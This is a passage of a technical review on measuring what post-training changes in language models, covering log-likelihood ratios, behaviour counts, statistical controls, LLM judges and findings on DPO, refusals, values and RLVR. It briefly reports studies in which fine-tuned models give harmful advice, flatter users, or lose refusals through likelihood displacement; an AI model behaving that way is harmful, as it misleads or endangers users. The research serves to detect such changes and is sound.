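Let $B$ be the set of all rollouts that show some behaviour. The behaviour's frequency $P(B)$ is the sum of their probabilities, and each rollout in $B$ has probability $P(y) = P(B)\,P(y \mid B)$, where $P(y \mid B)$ is its share of the total. (All of these probabilities also depend on the prompt.) Dividing the post-trained model's version of this equation by the reference model's and taking logarithms gives

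$$\log \frac{P_{\text{post}}(y)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \log \frac{P_{\text{post}}(B)}{P_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \log \frac{P_{\text{post}}(y \mid B)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid B)}.$$

The first term on the right is the same for every rollout in $B$. Averaged over the post-trained model's rollouts in $B$, the second term is a KL divergence by definition:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_{\text{post}}(\cdot \mid B)}\left[\log \frac{P_{\text{post}}(y)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \log \frac{P_{\text{post}}(B)}{P_{\text{ref}}(B)} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_{\text{post}}(\cdot \mid B) \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid B)\right).$$

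So the average score of a behaviour is its change in frequency plus its change in wording. In the refusal example, the frequency term is zero and the wording term is 6.9 nats.

Since a KL divergence can't be negative, the average is an upper limit on the frequency term. If the post-trained model's refusals average 0.5 nats, refusals became at most 1.65 times as common, and if the average is negative, they became rarer. The reference model's refusals give a lower limit, because averaging over them subtracts a KL divergence instead of adding one. If the two averages are 2.0 and 1.2 nats, the behaviour became between 3.3 and 7.4 times as common. The limits can be too far apart to be useful. In the example with 1,000 refusal wordings, they are 6.9 nats and minus infinity, because the post-trained model never uses 999 of the wordings. The limits hold only for the summed log-ratio, averaged over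 all the rollouts that show the behaviour or a random sample of them, and not for an average over the top-ranked rollouts.

Averaging the ratio itself, rather than its logarithm, over the reference model's refusals gives the change in frequency. If one refusal in 1,000 has a ratio of 1,000 and the rest have a ratio of zero, the average is 1, which correctly shows no change. But a sample of 100 refusals would miss the one with the high ratio about 90% of the time and give an estimate of zero. Counting how often each model refuses is much more reliable.

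With many prompts, the second term also includes changes in which prompts lead to the behaviour. A model might stop refusing dangerous requests and start refusing harmless ones, with the same total number of refusals. The frequency term would then be zero, even though this change matters far more than a change in wording. Defining the behaviour more narrowly, for instance as refusing a harmless request, solves this problem.

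For very short answers, one can add up the probabilities of all the wordings of each answer. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) did this for models that had to classify patients as high or low risk. It summed the probabilities of "HIGH", "High", "high" and similar variants, and did the same for "LOW". The two groups together held at least 98% of the probability in every test. Comparing such totals before and after training would measure a change in the decision rather than in its wording. It would also need fewer samples than counting sampled answers, since *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) proves that token probabilities give a more efficient estimate of how often a model makes a choice. Longer answers, such as refusals, have too many possible wordings to list, so they still require counting.

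### From a ranked list to a claim

The ranking suggests what to count. A reasonable procedure has four steps:

1. Take 50 rollouts from the top of the ranking, 50 from the bottom and 50 at random. Remove the scores, shuffle them, and sort them into groups by what they do. Only then look up where each one came from. If 60% of the top rollouts contain a bulleted list but 55% of the random ones do too, lists probably don't explain the high scores.
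2. Write a hypothesis that could turn out to be false. "The model became more sycophantic" is too vague. "When a user gives a wrong date, the post-trained model repeats it without correction more often than the SFT checkpoint does" is specific enough to test.
3. Decide what counts as an instance, including borderline cases, before seeing any new text.
4. Sample fresh rollouts from both models on new prompts, hide which model wrote each one, and count.

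The fresh rollouts are necessary because the ranking selects extreme cases. A feature that is common among those cases by chance will look just as common when someone checks the same rollouts again.

For the second step, *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) instructs a language model to write hypotheses that describe both the kind of prompt and the expected response. Kempf and colleagues add that a hypothesis can be too specific ("Model A uses '|' more often") or too abstract ("Model A produces better responses").

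Suppose that the post-trained model repeats the wrong date in 40 of 2,000 rollouts and the SFT checkpoint in 8 of 2,000, with one rollout per prompt. The rates are 2.0% and 0.4%, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{2000} + \frac{0.004 \times 0.996}{2000}} \approx 0.0034,$$

which gives a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 2.3 points. The difference is clearly real, but its relative size is less certain. The behaviour became five times as common, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.3 to 10.7 times. A factor of five is 1.6 nats, so if the 40 rollouts have an average log-ratio of 6 nats, the remaining 4.4 nats come from changes in wording or in the prompts that cause the mistake.

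With thousands of rollouts, a language model usually has to judge which ones show the behaviour, and its errors can distort the result. If it wrongly counts 1% of the answers that don't show the behaviour, the totals become about 60 and 28. The difference hardly changes, but the ratio falls from 5 to 2.1. The distortion is worse if the judge's accuracy depends on how an answer is worded. In the refusal example, the judge might catch every one of the post-trained model's standard refusals but miss a fifth of the reference model's more varied ones. It would then report refusal rates of 10% and 8% when both are really 10%, and with 2,000 rollouts from each model that difference would be statistically significant.

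LLM judges can be inconsistent. Kempf and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash two travel-guide answers that both recommended modest dress, "especially for women". It labelled one as assuming a female user but not the other. A person should therefore label a sample of answers from each model, without knowing which model wrote them, and use these labels to compare the judge's error rates on the two models.

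### Testing many hypotheses

A long ranking can suggest dozens of hypotheses, and some will pass a test by luck. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* handles this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of all $M$ hypotheses from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M} \times 0.05,$$

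and accepts the first $i$ hypotheses. This keeps the expected share of false ones among those accepted to about 5%.

The p-values come from a blind test. A language model reads a hypothesis and one new answer, then rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the first model's description. The summary statistic is the AUC, the probability that a random answer from the first model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the second, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

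One experiment compared Llama 2 7B with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Prompts about personality and values produced 135 hypotheses, and none passed in any of three runs. Even if the models were identical, about seven would be expected to pass an uncorrected test at the 5% level. The lack of passes is good evidence that the procedure doesn't routinely produce false differences, but it doesn't show that the two models behave alike. When the prompts were the openings of Wikipedia sentences, an average of 10 out of 50 hypotheses passed, and they mostly described vague, incomplete or incorrect completions.

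Passing this test also doesn't make every part of a hypothesis true. One hypothesis that passed was that a Llama model told digressive stories, contradicted itself and occasionally endorsed problematic statements, whereas a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning worked step by step and mentioned its ethical limits. The rater could have distinguished the two models by the step-by-step reasoning alone. The researchers accept this and describe validated hypotheses as indicators of a difference, not exact accounts of it. Finding out whether the original model endorses problematic statements more often requires counting those statements separately.

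### Controls

A real difference in the counts can still have an uninteresting cause. These controls test the most likely ones:

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Two sets of rollouts from the same model | The analysis finds differences where there are none |
| A model fine-tuned on neutral data | Any further training would have had this effect |
| Answers of matched length and format | The behaviour only follows from a change in length or layout |
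| Paraphrases of the top rollouts | Training favoured certain words, whatever they mean |
| A search of the training data | The model is reproducing a memorised passage |

The first control is to give the two sets arbitrary labels and put them through the same reading and counting. Every difference that remains after this is false. This tests the people or language models that write the hypotheses, as well as the numerical noise in the scores.

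The neutral model needs the same starting checkpoint, amount of data and training settings as the model under study. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained one set of models on depressive choices and another on healthy ones, and compared their next-token probabilities. Effects that both kinds of training share largely cancel. But "healthy" data isn't neutral, because it also teaches a behaviour, so the difference could come from either set of training data. Comparing each fine-tuned model with the original helps to separate their effects.

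Kempf and colleagues' results show why this control matters. When they compared Gemma 2 9B with the version trained to assume a female user, they found with both of their methods that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive. These differences were real, but the training wasn't meant to produce them. Without a model trained on a similar amount of other data, we can't tell whether they came from the gender data or from fine-tuning in general.

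Answer length needs particular care because it can account for other differences between models. Kempf and colleagues also studied a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, whose answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original model. A 68-token answer has little room for warnings, so the model may omit them only because its answers are short. Asking both models for about 100 words of plain prose tests this. If the difference in warnings disappears, length explains it. Users would still receive fewer warnings in practice, so both results belong in the experiment's report.

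In the paraphrase test, someone rewords the top rollouts without changing their meaning and scores the paraphrases under both models. If the paraphrases also score high, the change isn't tied to a few specific words. A low score is harder to interpret. If training raised refusals from 10% to 50% but left them all with the same wording, every paraphrase would score very low even though refusals had become five times as common. Training can even shift paraphrases in the opposite direction, as it did in Razin and colleagues' experiment with agreement.

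A search of the training data should include near matches as well as exact ones. A shared 50-word passage is strong evidence of memorisation, unlike a shared five-word stock phrase. Even a long match doesn't rule out a general change in behaviour, because a model can memorise an example and also learn a habit from it. One can test for the habit by counting how often the behaviour occurs on prompts that don't resemble any in the training data.

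Comparing the models' internal features can mislead in a similar way to comparing strings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature. Current dictionary learning methods, including crosscoders, can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one, so the review recommends treating supposedly new features as hypotheses. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues test such features by steering, as Jacob and Santiago did. They steer both the original and the fine-tuned model to find out whether the original already had the capability. Token replacement is the equivalent test for tokens with high log-ratios.

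### Could a language model simply describe the differences?

Since the final claim depends on counting outputs, one could skip the likelihoods and have a language model look for differences in the outputs directly. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) used one language model to propose differences between two sets of texts and another to verify them.

Kempf and colleagues tested a version that compares two models. Both models answered 1,000 real user prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between each pair of answers. A program grouped similar differences, and Gemini summarised each group as one hypothesis. The researchers discarded any group in which less than 65% of the differences pointed to the same model.

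The comparison method used a sparse autoencoder. A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, processed all the answers while the autoencoder recorded which features were active. The features whose frequency differed most between the two models' answers became hypotheses.

They used 500 new prompts to evaluate the hypotheses. For each prompt, a judge decided which answer showed the behaviour more strongly, or that neither did. The *frequency* of a hypothesis is the share of prompts on which the judge chose one of the answers, and its *accuracy* is the share of those choices that matched the hypothesis. An accuracy of 50% is what guessing would give. Earlier work had combined the two into a single number, equivalent to

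$$\text{frequency} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1).$$

This measure gives the same score, 0.1, to a behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts with perfect accuracy and to one that appears on every prompt with 55% accuracy. Kempf and colleagues report frequency and accuracy separately. They also had language models rate how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was from 1 to 5, and recorded how many hypotheses held up on the data that had suggested them.

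Some of the hypotheses show what the methods found:

| Newer model | Method | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen trained on risky advice | Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Qwen trained on risky advice | Autoencoder | Gives potentially harmful advice, often oversimplified or overconfident | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen trained on risky advice | Language model | Writes much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
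| Gemini preview | Language model | Uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini preview | Autoencoder | Uses more table symbols, such as pipes and hyphens | 95.7% | 9.2% |

Overall, the two methods were similar in accuracy, frequency and interest. The language model's descriptions were more abstract, with average ratings of 3.8 to 4.3 across the three pairs of models, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the autoencoder's. Neither method produced very interesting hypotheses, with average interest ratings between 1.8 and 2.7.

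Average accuracy was above 87% for both methods on the two deliberately fine-tuned models, but on Gemini it was 63% for the language-model method and 72% for the autoencoder method. Ordinary updates are probably closer to the Gemini case. The perfect score for harmful advice is based on only 17 prompts, so the true accuracy could be as low as about 80%. The evaluation covers only the hypotheses that each method proposed, so it can't show how many differences both missed.

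Even so, this is a strong baseline. It works without access to weights, and its output is a testable sentence. Free text can also reveal changes that a narrow likelihood test misses. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects* includes a version of Llama 3 8B in which researchers had edited ten facts. The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" on a standard set of personality questions hardly changed, but the model's longer answers often turned to the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, apparently because the edited facts included the capital of Albania.

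Likelihoods could be most useful for choosing which outputs to describe. If a behaviour occurs 1% of the time, a language model that reads 20 random pairs of answers has an 82% chance of seeing no example of it. If training made that behaviour much more likely, ranking outputs by log-ratio could put the examples near the top. But changes in wording would also rank highly, and the language model might propose hypotheses about those instead.

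Kempf and colleagues came closest to testing this in a side experiment with KL divergence. They scored each token by dividing the divergence between the two models by the sum of their entropies, and had a language model compare 20 short continuations from each model at the highest-scoring positions. The results were mostly formatting differences, such as whether a formula had one dollar sign or two around it. The choice of score may partly explain this, because dividing by entropy favours positions where both models are nearly certain of different tokens, and fixed formatting habits create such positions. The published examples also all come from the two Gemini versions, where the main methods found many formatting changes too. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ranking whole rollouts.

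Other work has combined scores with descriptions. *BehaviorBox* (2025) groups words in context by how differently two models predict them, then labels the groups. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023) ranks sentences by how badly a language model's predictions match recorded brain activity, has GPT-3 propose what distinguishes the sentences, and tests the proposals on held-out text. Both show that scores and descriptions can be combined, but neither tests whether the log-ratios of rollouts help find what post-training changed.

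Kocher and colleagues ran their GPT-5 auditor with and without the list of tokens from Diff Mining, and a similar design would suit this test. One describer would receive 100 rollouts chosen by log-ratio, and another would receive 100 chosen at random from the same models and prompts. Someone would then count the hypothesised behaviours in fresh rollouts to see how many of each describer's hypotheses hold up. If the random selection does equally well, the likelihoods add nothing at this step, and the comparison doesn't need the models' weights.

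## What the comparisons have shown about post-training

Most published comparisons only count the tokens on which two models disagree, and most of the others study RLVR on mathematics. Few isolate preference training, and those that do usually score answers from a dataset rather than the preference-trained model's own rollouts. The findings on style and format are therefore better supported than those on refusals, values or flattery.

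### Style and format

In 2023, Lin and colleagues had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 instructions using greedy decoding and checked how each of its tokens ranked in the base model's predictions. They called a position *unshifted* if the token ranked first, *marginal* if it ranked second or third, and *shifted* if it ranked lower. On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. The remaining 7.8% were shifted, slightly more than the 5–7% the paper reports across its three pairs of models.

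The shifted tokens were mostly words that organise an answer or set its tone, such as "Hello", "Thank", "However" and "Remember", along with words that begin refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Factual words usually appeared at unshifted positions. In one answer about the Chihuahua, these included the breed's name, weight and length.

None of the three pairs isolates preference training. Llama-2-chat had both SFT and RLHF, and the post-trained models in the other two pairs, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, had only SFT.

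The shifts also became smaller later in the response. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's chosen tokens had an average rank below 5 in the base model, and near the end the base model often gave them a probability close to 1. But by then the base model's context included a long passage written by the chat model. It is much easier for the base model to predict how an answer that opens with "Thank you for asking! The" will continue than to predict that opening.

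*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) found that a base model's uncertainty predicts where a chat model will disagree with it. The paper compared Llama-2-70b with its chat version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Where the base model's most likely token had a probability below 0.1, the chat model's most likely token was different more than 90% of the time. Positions where the base model's most likely token had a probability below 0.5 made up only 11% of all positions but included over 80% of the disagreements.

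Part of this pattern would appear even if training changed all positions equally. A relative change of 0.2 nats is enough to swap the two leading tokens if their probabilities are 0.30 and 0.25, but swapping them takes almost 4 nats if the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.02. Disagreement is therefore weaker evidence of a large training effect at positions where the leading tokens have similar probabilities than at positions where one token is much more likely than the rest.

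Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, used the same three classes to compare SFT with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. Both kinds of training used reasoning problems derived from computer programs:

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B: SFT and RLHF | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
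| *The Imitation Game*: SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| *The Imitation Game*: GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

In a 1,000-token answer, SFT would shift about 55 tokens and GRPO about 2. The gap fits the sparse changes that *Sparse but Critical* found under RLVR. But GRPO rewarded answers that a program could check, so the last row doesn't describe preference training. The models that the paper calls "base", such as Qwen3-8B, had also been post-trained, so the last two rows measure further training of models that could already hold a conversation and reason at length.

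The shifted words included "requested", "allowed" and "algorithm" after SFT, and "count", "sum" and "determined" after GRPO. *The Imitation Game* concludes that SFT taught the model to sound like the training data, whereas GRPO changed how it reasons. Lists of frequent words are weak evidence for this, because a model that had only learned to write "sum" more often would produce the same list. Nobody tested whether replacing these tokens made the answers worse.

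Counts of this kind also ignore the size of each change. If the top token's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.95, its log-ratio is 0.87 nats, but the position still counts as unshifted. Small changes can also add up over a long answer. In one of the paper's GRPO runs, the KL divergence from the starting model stayed below 0.004 while the average answer grew from about 850 to 1,330 tokens. If that figure is an average per token, as training software usually reports it, the total for one answer could reach about 5 nats. A typical answer could then be up to 200 times as likely as it was under the starting model, even though nearly all of its tokens would count as unshifted.

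### Does this make alignment superficial?

Lin and colleagues took their counts as support for the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, from the 2023 paper *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all of its knowledge in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. *LIMA* supported it indirectly, by showing that SFT on only 1,000 examples can produce a good assistant.

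The claim about knowledge has good support. Besides the unshifted factual words, Fei and colleagues offer evidence from an experiment in which a small chat model helps a large base model. The large model writes until its favourite token has a probability below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. The small model then supplies one word, and the large model continues. Only about 10% of the tokens come from the small model. The scores below are accuracies in percent, and the averages cover 11 tests:

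| Test and large model | Large base model | Small chat model | The two combined | Large chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, Llama-2-70b | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Average, Gemma-2-27b | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| Average, OLMo-7b | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |
| Joining the last letters of words, Gemma-2-27b | 6.7 | 4.7 | 86.0 | 82.0 |

The small Gemma model could hardly do the last-letter task, so it can't have supplied the ability. The large base model evidently already had the ability but needed help to use it. Some of the improvement probably comes from getting the base model to answer at all, since the tests gave instructions without examples. An average of 12.4% for a 27-billion-parameter model looks more like a failure to follow the format than a lack of knowledge.

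The same experiment counts against the stronger claim that post-training changes only style. Changing a tenth of the tokens raised accuracy from 12% to 70%, so a small share of changed tokens can produce a large change in behaviour.

The token counts can be very misleading when post-training changes how often a model refuses. Suppose a base model begins its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure" 98% of the time and with "I", as in "I can't help with that", 2% of the time. Post-training swaps these two probabilities and changes nothing else. In a 100-token refusal, the first token is marginal, because "I" was the base model's second choice, and the other 99 are unshifted. No tokens are counted as shifted, although refusals have gone from 2% to 98% of answers.

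Lin and colleagues also count safety disclaimers and refusal words as stylistic tokens. Their conclusion that alignment is about style depends partly on this definition, because whether a model helps with a dangerous request is not only a matter of style. Their evidence that pretraining supplies the knowledge is much stronger than their evidence that post-training leaves the model's decisions unchanged.

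The pattern is also less simple for models that reason at length. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B write solutions and checked how often its tokens differed from the top choices of smaller Qwen models. With a 1.5-billion-parameter base or instruction-tuned model, disagreement fell to about 20% early in the response, then rose and stayed around 30%. Within each sentence, disagreement fell from about 40% at the first word to 15% a few words later. Words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively" were common where the models disagreed.

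These models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison isn't a before-and-after measurement. Size doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement, because a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model disagreed with the large one much less throughout. A long passage of reasoning did not make these models keep checking their work, although a long passage of assistant text may be enough to make a base model continue like an assistant.

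### Why preferred answers can become less likely

DPO can reduce the probability of the answers that people preferred. Its loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, one for the preferred answer and one for the rejected. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways to increase this difference. The preferred answer can become more likely while the rejected one becomes less likely, both can become more likely with the preferred one rising further, or both can become less likely with the rejected one falling further.

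A single training step shows when the preferred answer falls. Let $g_+$ and $g_-$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. DPO moves the parameters in the direction $g_+ - g_-$. For a small step, the changes in log-probability are therefore proportional to

$$\text{preferred: } \|g_+\|^2 - g_+ \cdot g_-, \qquad \text{rejected: } g_+ \cdot g_- - \|g_-\|^2.$$

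The gap between the log-likelihoods of the preferred and rejected answers grows by $\|g_+ - g_-\|^2$, so the step never shrinks it. But the preferred answer becomes less likely whenever $g_+ \cdot g_-$ exceeds $\|g_+\|^2$. This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is larger. It is likely when the two answers say nearly the same thing, because an update that lowers the likelihood of one tends to lower the likelihood of the other.

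The lost probability has to go somewhere, and much of it goes to whatever the model already found most likely. Suppose training pushes down a token that has a probability of only 0.01 at some position. With one adjustable logit per token, the gradient lowers that token's logit and raises each of the others in proportion to its probability. The last column gives the resulting changes in log-probability, per unit of step size:

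| Token | Probability before | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 0.70 | +0.17 |
| First alternative | 0.20 | −0.33 |
| Second alternative | 0.09 | −0.44 |
| Rejected token | 0.01 | −1.52 |

Only the most likely token gains probability, while the two alternatives lose it even though neither was rejected. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. If the preferred and rejected answers were single tokens after the same prompt, the upward push on the preferred token would cancel the alternatives' loss. Longer answers diverge after a few words, so the upward and downward pushes act in different contexts and no longer cancel.

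Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured how output probabilities changed during real training. They compared models with the SFT checkpoint they started from, so the changes reflect only preference training. In one experiment, they trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. After ordinary DPO, the log-probability of preferred answers had fallen by 11.90 nats, making them about 150,000 times less likely, and that of rejected answers had fallen by 26.35 nats. The log-probability of the model's most likely output had risen by 5.85 nats.

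They also scored answers unrelated to the pair, and repeated the test with other training objectives. All the changes are in nats:

| Training objective | Gap between preferred and rejected | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after a longer SFT stage | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
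| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

IPO and Cal-DPO are variants that limit how far the gap can grow. Gate-DPO, Mouiche and Bahi's method, pushes a rejected answer's probability down less strongly once that answer is already improbable. The second and last rows would look nearly identical to someone who tracked only the gap, but the change in the preferred answers differs by more than 13 nats.

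The exact sizes of these drops in likelihood may not carry over to large models, because Pythia-410M is tiny and the training ran for five or six passes over the data. The drops were also measured on fixed answers from a dataset. A preference-trained model's own rollouts have a positive log-ratio on average, as they must for any pair of models, so the drops apply to text that the model has largely stopped generating.

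A fall in the likelihood of the preferred answers can be harmless. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a model whose answers usually rate 9 out of 10, trained on pairs in which the preferred answer rates 8 and the rejected one 6. Making the 8s more likely would make this model worse. The situation is realistic, since about 80% of the preferred answers in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they were training.

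The fall in the probability of preferred answers can also be dangerous. *Unintentional Unalignment*, an earlier paper by Razin and colleagues (2024), calls this fall *likelihood displacement* and shows that the probability can move to answers with the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they used DPO to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more reliably, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In many of the training pairs, both answers were refusals, so lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered the probability of the preferred one.

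This is the clearest evidence linking a change in likelihoods from preference training to a change in refusals. The conclusion depends on counting refusals as well as scoring text, because the log-ratio on the preferred answers would be negative whether the model had shifted probability to better answers or to harmful ones.

### Values

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) varied the opinions in the training data and measured which ones the model adopted. It used multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, selecting those where the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, chose different answers. Across the training sets, the share of examples favouring the first group's answer ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and the remaining examples favoured the second group's.

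The researchers trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along five paths. They couldn't usefully compare the trained models with the base models, which chose the first option, whatever it was, on at least 94.9% of the survey questions. A log-ratio against the base model would mostly have measured whether the trained model had learned to answer survey questions.

Instead, they counted how often each trained model's top answer matched each group's majority. If 70% of the examples favoured the first group and the model sided with that group 90% of the time, the *amplification* was 20 percentage points. Averaged over the uneven training sets, it can't exceed 25 points. The table gives the averages for questions about party, reworded from those in training, along with the models' confidence after training on evenly split data. Confidence is 0 if all the options are equally likely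 and 1 if the model is certain:

| Training path | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Confidence with evenly split data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.8 | 14.6 | 16.8 | below 0.25 |
| SFT, DPO | 17.9 | 17.3 | 16.1 | about 0.7 |
| SFT, GRPO | 11.4 | 1.9 | 13.1 | about 0.5 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.2 | 6.1 | 4.0 | above 0.9 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 17.3 | 17.6 | 8.1 | almost 0.8 |

SFT and DPO show similar amplification here, but probably for different reasons. A model that learns a 70:30 split perfectly from SFT gives the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but always taking its top answer produces the more common one 100% of the time.

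DPO can change the probabilities themselves far more, turning a modest majority in the data into near-certainty in the model. If one answer in a pair is preferred 70% of the time, the loss is lowest when $\beta$ times the difference in log-ratios equals $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. The study used $\beta = 0.1$, so the difference would be 8.5 nats. If the two answers started out equally likely, the preferred one would become almost 5,000 times as likely as the other. Training may stop well before this point.

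The same formula helps explain another finding from the study. The researchers used SFT to give Llama 3.1 8B a strong preference for one party's answers, then trained it again on evenly split data. A second round of SFT removed the preference, but DPO left it almost intact. With a 50:50 split, DPO's loss is lowest when the difference in log-ratios is zero, which means no change from the checkpoint where DPO started. SFT has no such reference, so it pulls the probabilities towards 50:50 wherever they begin. A model can therefore have a log-ratio near zero after DPO and still have a strong preference from an earlier stage.

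The study reports that amplification persists, at a lower level, when it compares full answer distributions instead of top answers. The drop was largest for SFT, as one would expect. That check isn't decisive because it measures the model's distance from the two groups' actual answers, which are often close together. If 55% of one group and 45% of the other choose an option, a model that exactly reproduces a 70% training share is more extreme than both groups and would get an agreement score of 100%. Comparing the model's probabilities directly with the training share would be a better test.

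The study isolates the effect of preference training because it compares the same model before and after DPO. But the answers are option numbers, and the preference data was deliberately constructed. The study shows how the methods respond to a lopsided set of opinions, not which values models learn from ordinary preference data. The differences that Christian and colleagues found between Llama and Gemma don't show this either, since they seem to come from pretraining.

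### Diversity and flattery

The confidence figures are also relevant to the loss of diversity. Models' confidence in their answers was low after SFT on evenly split data and much higher after a DPO stage. Squeezing would have this effect because it moves probability towards the output that is already most likely, but a small $\beta$ could also cause it. If a few questions happened to have 15 examples for one group and 10 for the other, DPO's optimum would favour the first answer by about 4 nats.

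In the 7B version of OLMo 2, SFT narrowed the range of stories more than DPO did, so preference training is not solely to blame for repetitive outputs. This comparison measured the variety of the stories, not their likelihoods. Scoring many stories under each checkpoint would show whether DPO concentrated probability on stories that were already likely under the SFT model or moved it to others.

Likelihood comparisons have produced even less evidence about flattery. Researchers have mostly counted flattering answers, which shows how often a model flatters but not which training stage made a particular flattering answer more likely. They could compare likelihoods using the public checkpoints of OLMo and Tülu 3. Until someone does, anyone who claims that preference training increases flattery needs other evidence.

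### New behaviour, or old behaviour made more likely?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the best-known version of this dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with their RLVR versions, counting a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts was right. The RLVR models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when both were given a large number of attempts.

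Suppose a base model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts, which gives it a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. If RLVR raises the success rate on most problems but lowers it to zero on this one, the RLVR model is more likely to give a good answer in one try, but it solves fewer problems when given many tries.

Yue and colleagues backed up this result with likelihoods. They measured the *perplexity* of the RLVR model's solutions under the base model, which for a solution of $T$ tokens is

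$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\log P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\right).$$

A lower perplexity means that the base model assigns a higher probability to the typical token. The RLVR model's solutions had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's solutions, while solutions from OpenAI's o1, a separate reasoning model, had higher perplexities. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model could already produce the RLVR model's reasoning, and that training had made that reasoning more likely.

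Two replies dispute the evidence from repeated attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that a base model given many attempts sometimes reaches the right number through bad reasoning. When they also required correct reasoning, as judged by a language model, the RLVR model stayed ahead. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained for much longer and on more varied tasks. They report that the trained model solves some problems that the starting model fails no matter how many attempts it gets.

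*ProRL* started from a model already trained to imitate a reasoning model, so its result isn't about a base model. A model that fails every attempt may also still have the ability being tested. After 256 failures, its true success rate could be as high as about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. The two sides may be describing different amounts of training. A short run could mostly reinforce solutions that the starting model already finds, while a long one could build on them until it reaches solutions that the starting model would almost never write.

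Base-model likelihoods can't settle the dispute in the way Yue and colleagues' comparison suggests, because a low perplexity doesn't mean the model would often write such text. If a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence has a perplexity of 1.43, compared with about 1.84 for a typical sequence, but it comes up only once in about 3,000 trillion tries. In the same way, a solution made entirely of likely tokens can have a lower perplexity than the base model's usual output and still be of a kind the model almost never writes.

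Like the mean log-ratio, perplexity can hide the few tokens that determine a solution. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token solution with a perplexity of 1.20 had a probability of 0.01 under the base model instead of 0.8, the perplexity would rise only to 1.25, but the solution would be about $10^{19}$ times less likely. Perplexity is therefore poorly suited to detecting the sparse but important changes that RLVR tends to make.

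A low probability under the base model doesn't prove that post-training created a new behaviour. A solution may have a low probability only because of its wording. Models also normally give every token a probability above zero, so in a literal sense all post-training makes already possible outputs more or less likely, and it is pointless to ask whether the base model *could* produce an answer.

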